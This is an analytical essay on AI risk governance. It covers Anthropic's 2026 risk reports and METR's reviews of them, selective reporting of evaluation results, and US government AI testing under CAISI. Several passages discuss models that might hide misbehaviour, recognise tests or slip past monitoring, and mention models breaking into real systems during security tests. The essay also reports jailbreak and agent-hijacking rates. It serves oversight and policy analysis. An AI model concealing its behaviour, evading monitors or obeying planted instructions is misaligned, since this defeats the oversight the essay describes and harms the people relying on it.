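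The same rule applies to campaigners. Suppose better tests in April reduce the estimate to 0.1%. The expected loss falls to $4 million, so the delay is no longer worth its cost. A campaigner who still wants the delay has to argue that an attack would do more than $20 billion of damage, or that the delay would cost less than $4 million.

A minister may have good reasons to change the threshold, such as learning that the delay would also hold up a useful medical tool. The rule allows this, but she should publish and explain the newly discovered harm from the delay, so that others can see that she changed her mind.

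### Limits of the formula

The formula needs a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can supply one for the most extreme risks. For narrower risks, a range may be enough. If the assessors' estimates all lie between 1% and 10%, they exceed the 0.5% threshold and the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The disagreement does matter if the estimates run from 0.1% to 5%, because they then fall on both sides of the threshold. The minister could say beforehand that she will use the middle estimate of five named assessors, though choosing the assessors then becomes another opportunity for selection.

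Very large harms cause a different problem, because the formula would justify almost any precaution against them on almost no evidence. If L is the death of everyone alive, and each of the eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a $20 billion precaution is worthwhile at a probability of one in four million. No test of an AI model can distinguish that probability from zero, and most people would reasonably want some other limit.

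Precautions also rarely work completely. If the month's delay only halved the chance of an attack, the threshold would double to 1%. The same reasoning applies to the process rules that Casper and colleagues favour. A reporting rule that costs a hundredth as much as the delay, but directly prevents only a hundredth of the harm, has the same threshold as the delay, so its low cost alone does not justify it. The argument for such rules is that the information they produce will improve later decisions, a benefit that a formula for a single decision leaves out.

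The formula compares acting now with never acting. It doesn't cover waiting, though a government can often spend a few weeks learning more before it decides. Waiting makes sense if the harm is unlikely to happen in the meantime and the new evidence could change the decision. It makes less sense if the harm would be irreversible or if nobody is gathering the evidence.

People who agree on the probability of an attack may also disagree about whose losses count. If the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, delaying release benefits it only when the probability is above 5%, whereas the public's threshold is 0.5%. At a probability of 2%, the developer gains by releasing the model immediately and everyone else gains from the delay. The developer may then call the evidence insufficient, even though the disagreement is about who would pay for the damage.

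It isn't known whether politicians would keep to a threshold they had announced. Christensen and Moynihan told councillors that they would have to defend their answers, but did not ask them to choose a standard of proof before seeing the figures. An experiment that added this step would be cheap to run.

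## AI companies' risk reports and their outside reviewers

Some AI companies have said in advance what a model would have to do for them to tighten its safeguards. The executives who apply these rules also have models to sell, and their own staff collect most of the evidence. In a risk report, the company publishes its own judgement of how dangerous its models are.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has shown several of its risk reports to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI. METR has often seen private material as well as the public version, so outsiders can learn roughly what Anthropic left out. Outsiders know less about what most other developers leave out, and those omissions could be worse.

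### How Anthropic reached its ratings

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models up to 15 July. It discusses misalignment (a model acting in ways its developer would object to), AI that speeds up AI research, and AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is, notes that the risk rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for AI research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of that rating because its best tests had become too easy to measure further progress. The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

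Anthropic built the misalignment rating from three kinds of material. It tested the models, it monitored how they behaved when its own staff used them, and it used a chain of argument to connect these results to a conclusion about catastrophe. The argument consists of eight numbered claims. It divides misalignment into types that Anthropic has already seen, unknown types that would appear in many situations, and unknown types that would appear only in certain situations. For each type, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent:

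| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm | Share that safeguards would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown, in many situations | Very low (claim 3) | No estimate | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, in certain situations | Low when combined with the harm (claim 4) | Combined with the chance | Low (claim 5) |

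Most of these entries depend on claim 1, that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. If they are good at it, the absence of bad behaviour in tests and monitoring means much less. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one did.

An example with invented numbers shows how much such a shared assumption matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that models can't hide their behaviour. If they can't, the probability of a serious fault is 1% and safeguards would miss it 25% of the time, so the chance of an unstopped fault is 0.25%. If they can, the probability of a serious fault is 15% and safeguards would miss it 90% of the time, so the chance is 13.5%. The overall risk is then about 1.6%. Averaging each figure separately and multiplying the averages would give 0.8%, about half the right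 answer. About 86% of the risk comes from the 10% chance that claim 1 is wrong, so a reviewer with little time should spend most of it checking that claim.

Anthropic rated the risk "low" rather than "very low", the level its claims implied at face value, because it was uncertain about those claims. thezvi agreed with that step but complained that Anthropic elsewhere conceded objections without changing its conclusions.

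### METR agreed for a different reason

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. A low rating based on limited abilities offers little reassurance about the next model, which may be more capable, whereas good monitoring might also catch dangerous behavior in that model.

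Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If a company would rate a dangerous model "low" risk nearly as often as a safe one, the rating is weak evidence that a model is safe, like a single pass picked from twenty tests.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An executive could truthfully announce that outside reviewers agreed the risk was low, but the announcement would leave out both their reason for agreeing and their doubts about the monitoring.

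In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion in May but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

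Miscounting the answer was probably an honest mistake, and one answer matters only because the survey was so small. Anthropic planned to correct the public version, and METR published its reviews of the original and the planned revision together, so readers could see what outside criticism had changed.

### Was Anthropic's research moving twice as fast?

A model reaches an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy if AI doubles the pace of progress from what it was before AI helped with the research. According to the public August report, AI had sped up progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

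The private report that METR read was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

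The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, as the CIA did when it cut "we assess" from its public paper on Iraq. The omission matters more here because the estimated indicator of 1.97 was only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely.

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with its researchers. Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of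 the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could say it had now met the threshold without conceding that its August statement was wrong.

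METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in making its estimate. Anthropic explained that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since anyone who worries about a race between AI companies should not want one of them to publish information that speeds up the others. But a company protecting its commercial lead would give the same reason, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the secrecy a bigger problem, because a second group of experts might have interpreted the evidence differently.

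### What the public version alone could tell a reader

In August a reader could see the ratings, the eight claims and a list of limitations. For example, Anthropic warned that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that they might be better at hiding than it thought. The reader could also see that Anthropic had removed some text, but not whether the missing text made the models look safer or more dangerous. The table compares the public version with what METR later revealed:

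| Question | Public report in August | What METR's reviews added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How high is the risk from misalignment? | Low | Probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited |
| Would safeguards stop most catastrophic harm? | Probably | Withheld examples suggest that monitoring is weaker than it looks |
| Has AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's research? | Not yet | The private estimate was just under two, and a doubling was plausible |
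| Have the models crossed the early warning threshold? | No | Plausibly yes |

Readers can't assume the worst about redactions, because companies have innocent reasons for making them. A company that redacts embarrassing examples along with trade secrets therefore benefits from the same kind of doubt as the silent managers in Dye's model. A reviewer can reduce this doubt without revealing the secrets by stating whether the hidden material made the conclusion look stronger or weaker, as METR did in October.

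The delay in outside review was also a problem. METR's first review came two months after the report, and its second came nearly three months after. thezvi noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help the company keep to its mission, could have requested an outside review of the report but did not. If the trust had requested one before publication, the reviewers' disagreements could have appeared beside the ratings.

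### Evidence from other companies

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published results from dangerous capability tests, some of which looked high, but usually did not explain why those results meant that the model was safe. This criticism is now only partly true of Anthropic, whose August 2026 report sets out its argument claim by claim. METR and others could therefore say which steps they doubted, but METR still found the evidence too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

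METR has also tried to compare companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that companies use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. So a reviewer can work with four competitors and still publish most of what matters, at least when assessing the danger from internally used agents.

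The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for companies' and governments' responses to outside findings. Stephen Casper, who also led the paper on evidence-based policy, and three co-authors reviewed 449 evaluation reports by governments, universities and testing organisations. They identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard that the company said it had added because of the finding. They also tracked 211 adverse findings and found that policymakers had taken up 40, but only one case involved binding action.

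The 86% is an upper limit on the share of warnings that companies ignored. The true share could be much lower, because a company may fix a problem quietly or replace the model without mentioning who found the fault, and its lawyers may prefer that. The study does show that outsiders usually can't find out whether a warning had any effect. It covers reports up to August 2026, before Anthropic gave evaluators employee-like access, and nobody yet knows whether that access will improve the record.

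Outside review can also improve a company's evidence before the reviewer reaches any conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff gathering material for METR found a batch of transcripts that their first search had missed, and that it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

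### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Before releasing a model, a company trains and tests many versions of it. The website Chatbot Arena ranked models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), found that a few large companies could test many versions there privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer whose models were also on the site. The site's operators denied that the practice was unfair, saying that other companies could also submit more versions.

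Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if no score is falsified. Suppose a company tests 27 versions of a model for some harmful behaviour, using 100 prompts on each. All 27 really misbehave 10% of the time. By chance, some will misbehave on 13 prompts and others on 6. The best of the 27 will on average misbehave on only 4 or 5. If the company publishes that result alone, readers will think the model is more than twice as safe as it is.

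Testing 27 versions is fine, and if one really is safer, the company should release it. To guard against a lucky result, the company should test the chosen version again on new prompts and publish that result along with the number of versions tried. In this example, the rate would return to about 10% in the second test, because the first result was luck.

The Arena figures cover one leaderboard in 2025 and don't show that companies choose their safety results in the same way. But the statistical problem remains, and may have grown now that companies run so many tests. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. A company with that many results could support almost any description of its model by quoting three of them.

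### Reporting standards and a table of claims

STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, calls for developers to report what result would have changed their minds. Audit cards, which Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed in *Audit Cards* (2025), describe the circumstances of an evaluation: who the evaluators are, what they examined, how they did it, what access they had, how they protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. Most of the evaluation reports the researchers reviewed left out important parts of this information, such as conflicts of interest or the type of access.

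Both would help readers judge the tests a company chose to report, but might not reveal tests it left out. Revealing those requires tests to be registered in advance. STREAM also covers only chemical and biological risks, while METR's main disagreements with Anthropic were about monitoring and the pace of research.

A table linking each claim to its evidence would fit those disagreements better. For each claim, the company would list every relevant test it had run, the results, the result that would have overturned the claim, and who outside the company had checked it. In the last column, the company would state whether the public version omits anything relevant and whether the omitted material supports or weakens the claim. In August, the row for "AI has not doubled the pace of our research" would have shown a threshold of 2 next to an estimate just below 2. Anthropic could have published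 those two numbers without revealing any details of its training methods.

Such a table would take a lot of work for a 186-page report, and a company could still omit an awkward test. But a reviewer with access to the company's records could check whether the table was complete much faster than they could evaluate the whole argument. The table would also show how many claims depend on the same test, which multiplying separate factors tends to hide.

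### The right to publish

METR's agreements with Anthropic have varied a great deal:

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, sabotage risk | Drafts with and without redactions | It made redactions in its own report and asked METR whether they were appropriate |
| September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores, written answers, one interview and ten working days' use of the model | It could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final wording |
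| October 2026, misalignment | The internal risk report only | It could veto or redact the review but did neither |
| November 2026, pace of research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence |

Anthropic showed METR all the text it redacted from its 2025 risk report. This practice is worth copying because a reviewer who has both versions can judge whether the redactions change what a reader would conclude. Anthropic (2025) said it redacted some text because it could help people misuse AI, and other text because it was commercially sensitive and offered too little public benefit to justify publishing it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) confirms that METR received both the redacted and unredacted versions.

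METR's summary of the September 2026 assessment appeared in Anthropic's system card, and METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had been able to edit the summary. Even though METR approved the text, it deserves less weight than one METR controlled.

METR's November terms let it disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had done something similar in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Sato, who worked on that evaluation, listed what was missing from the public report, such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and confirmed that none of it had affected the conclusions. Such a statement puts almost no burden on the company and should be a minimum condition of any review.

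In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The team has six evaluators, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, evaluators will see the material and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

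The November assessment shows the weakness of this approach. METR learned more than in any of the other three reviews, but the public saw little of the evidence that had persuaded it. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because if they publish only verdicts, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly ones. Cotra works at METR, so her proposal would expose her own employer to criticism. She accepted that trade secrets would make complete openness impossible.

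### Who pays the reviewer

METR does not take cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it says they have provided access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

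A reviewer who gives an unfavorable verdict may not get another contract. A fixed fee doesn't remove this pressure if the company chooses whom to hire next year. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Rechecking may also work less well for AI, because judging whether a model hides its intentions is much harder than measuring smoke.

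AI companies could pay into a common fund whose managers assign reviewers to them. The managers would also have to be independent, and random assignment would be hard while only a few organisations can do the work. As a first step, a company could sign multi-year review contracts that it can't end because of a bad review.

### Too friendly or too alarmed?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't end its regulator's access.

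Gyges also examines METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI. Its own main backers have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works there and is married to the company's president. METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

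Coefficient Giving is also closely associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members regard an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. This invites the opposite complaint, that evaluators from these circles expect to find danger and need it to justify their work. Both complaints could be true of the same reviewer, who could be too alarmed about AI in general and too trusting of a company whose staff share those worries.

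METR's published reviews don't fully fit either the complaint that it is alarmist or the complaint that it is too friendly to AI companies. In May, October and November 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that the current risk was low or very low, which is hard to explain if it was set on finding danger. It also called the evidence inadequate and challenged Anthropic on a threshold with real consequences, which a overly friendly reviewer would have avoided. But someone who suspects friendliness can reply that METR has criticised the reasoning each time without disputing the rating. Outsiders can't see the redacted evidence, which might settle this argument.

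A reviewer's ties to effective altruism or to a company do not show that a finding is wrong, and officials who want to ignore a review can cite those ties as selectively as any other evidence. Many people who know enough to assess these models have worked for AI companies, taken grants from people worried about AI, or both, so excluding them all would leave few competent reviewers. Accenture has different conflicts of interest, because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and Anthropic is paying it.

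Giving the same private material to two reviewers with different conflicts of interest would be more practical. If a nonprofit worried about catastrophe and a firm that profits from AI both judged the monitoring weak, neither reviewer's bias would easily explain their agreement. The reviewers would need to write their conclusions before comparing them, and the company would have to publish both.

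## Who publishes government and international assessments of AI

A government laboratory doesn't depend on AI companies for income, so in principle it could publish the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's review. Whether it can in practice depends on who controls its publications. In the United States, that control moved towards the White House during 2026. Britain's testing institute, the auditors who work for the US Congress, and the international panels on AI and climate change all have different arrangements.

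The main US unit for testing AI models is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency within the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "Super Intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

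### The DeepSeek evaluation

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised the industry that January by performing well despite low training costs. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

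Two of the comparisons concerned security. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer, and an attacker can hijack one by planting instructions in material that it reads. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these main results:

| Comparison | Result | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
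| Performance | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model | Software engineering and cyber tasks, where the gap was largest |
| Cost | A US model cost 35% less for similar performance | One US model, averaged over 13 benchmarks |
| Hijacking | DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | Simulated attacks on agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model |
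| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek complied with 94% of malicious requests, and the US models with 8% | One common technique, used on DeepSeek's most secure model |
| Propaganda | DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading narratives | Narratives of the Chinese Communist Party only |

The security results are the strongest part of CAISI's evaluation because the differences were very large even though CAISI reported them for the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

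The cost result is much weaker than the headline claim that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". One cheaper American model shows that a buyer could do better than DeepSeek, but not that American models are generally cheaper.

The propaganda result depends heavily on what the testers ask and in which language. NIST later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an official could truthfully quote either figure.

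According to NIST, Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, but only to assess the capabilities of American ones. Even a tester who followed this instruction perfectly would give the public more bad news about Chinese models than about American ones.

The press release also contained Lutnick's conclusion that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, CAISI called the results preliminary and wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model". It also warned that its measurements had known methodological limitations. Britain's rules for official statistics would have required Lutnick to put his comments in a separate document, but they appeared near the top of the same announcement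 as the findings. MeriTalk's headline repeated his conclusion rather than CAISI's caveats.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He pointed out that the report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. This is a fair answer to anyone who read "dangerous" as an accusation of spying, but it doesn't address the hijacking result, because an agent that obeys a stranger's instructions can leak a password even if its developer meant no harm.

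How CAISI handled results that suited the administration less is a better test of its independence. In April 2026 it evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind the leading American models. But NIST also reported that V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than the most cost-competitive American model in the evaluation on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive depending on the benchmark. CAISI published this even though Lutnick had celebrated American dominance the previous autumn. The evidence therefore suggests that selection occurred more in the choice of models to report on, and in how politicians presented the findings, than in the testing.

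### The reported halt in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order directed the Treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of another security agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA director would decide when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release.

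A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. CAISI would still test models and share results inside the government, according to the report. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but she neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

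The reported reason was officials' concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. This is a good reason to withhold the prompts that got past a model's safeguards, or the details of a software flaw that a model found, but a weaker reason to withhold a score. A criminal might learn from a score which model to use, but hospitals and banks could also use the score to prepare for attacks.

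The strongest public response came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the order's security aims and the NSA's involvement, but argued that open findings help other researchers. He also praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones.

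Budd was responding to press reports of the halt, so his letter doesn't prove that it happened, though it shows that an ally of the administration took the reports seriously. His argument for publication is partly selective, since he valued CAISI's reports for steering American businesses away from Chinese models. Someone who wants publication for that reason has less cause to demand reports on American models.

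### What CAISI kept publishing

The centre still publishes some research, although AP wrote in November that it "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of publications includes assessments of three Chinese models released after the reported halt: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It also includes guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on how to measure the help that AI gives people. It doesn't include a new assessment devoted to an American model.

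NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, nine days after CAISI finished the work. Like the DeepSeek V4 evaluation, it included findings favorable to a Chinese model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) at its release. Its overall abilities resembled those of an OpenAI model released about six months earlier, and its cyber abilities resembled those of an Anthropic model released about four months earlier. CAISI also found it potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, though its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models.

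For Kimi K3, CAISI worked with Britain's AI Security Institute. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed the model's release by only a week, and came out before Moonshot's deadline for making the files available to download. One of the tests was an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
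| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Known browser flaws that the model used to run its own code, out of 41 | No figure in the text | 0 | 20 on average |

NIST wrote in its summary that Kimi K3 "performs significantly below" the leading models. The same results would also support a headline that American models are much better at breaking into company networks. Readers could see that as an American lead or an American danger, and CAISI presented it as a lead. But it also explained that the testers had turned off safeguards that protect the public versions of the American models, and that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

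The text doesn't name the best American models. It reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and that two unnamed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Several explanations fit this record. The pause may have lasted only a few weeks, or officials may have exempted Chinese models from it. The pause may also have changed less than the reports suggested, because CAISI's published assessments of individual models had concentrated on Chinese ones since the summer of 2025. Under Biden, its predecessor had tested new American models jointly with Britain and published the results.

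CAISI has an innocent reason to treat Chinese and American models differently. It can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but it often sees American models before release under voluntary agreements, and a company might stop cooperating if CAISI published results without its consent. The reason doesn't change the effect on readers, though. Suppose CAISI tests ten models from each country and finds that three from each would help with a serious cyberattack. If it publishes only the Chinese results, the public hears about three dangerous Chinese models and no dangerous American ones, even though everything published is true.

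### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June, days after the reported halt, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two most advanced models from the American company Anthropic. The public couldn't examine the evidence behind this action. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user, according to PBS. It restored the models on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication about law and national security.

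In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said officials feared that users could word prompts to get around the safeguards in Fable 5 that block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. He added that few specifics were known.

CAISI had already shown how the government could support such a claim. Its DeepSeek evaluation reported that 94% of malicious requests got through, compared with 8% for the American models. If officials had published the same figures for Fable 5 and its main competitors, readers could have judged whether Anthropic's model was unusually easy to jailbreak, even if the prompts stayed secret.

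The comparison with rival models mattered because the administration had already been in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the administration had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The dispute doesn't show that the June order was retaliation, since officials can dislike a company and still be right that its model is unsafe. But without a figure for rival models, neither people who trusted the officials nor people who suspected them had evidence that could change their minds.

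### The secret testing framework

The voluntary framework for testing AI models was finished in August, but the White House did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covered the lawsuit in early September.

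The government answered quickly with 132 pages, nearly all redacted. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages disclosed almost nothing except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that secret criteria known only to a few powerful people invite corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

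Later in September, the two sides reached an agreement about the documents. But by early November, the national cyber director's office had declined to hand over key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Officials can reasonably keep the exact test questions secret, but they can still publish their thresholds, who decides whether a model is too dangerous, how long the decision takes and what a company can do if it disagrees.

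### Moving the centre towards the White House

The centre changed leaders repeatedly in 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, AP reported. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Reuters, according to a Taiwanese report, TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason for Fall's resignation, so it is not evidence of interference. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

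In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters repeated the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government made decisions about AI.

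AP reported a slightly different version on 8 November. Two former government officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

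ABC News also reports that critics of the move fear officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a president may well pay more attention to a unit that he controls.

The evidence for each step varies a good deal:

| Event in 2026 | Evidence |
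| --- | --- |
| The order gives the NSA's director control over sharing classified assessments | The order, as Budd's letter describes it |
| Officials tell CAISI to pause public reports | Unnamed sources. Later publications fit a partial or temporary halt |
| Anthropic withdraws two models on government orders | Anthropic's own statement |
| The models' safeguards are too easy to get around | Officials' stated concern, with no published test |
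| The centre's director resigns | A named department's spokesperson |
| The government withholds the testing framework | Redacted pages and a letter to Protect Democracy |
| The centre's officials begin answering to the White House | Unnamed current and former officials, in two separate reports |

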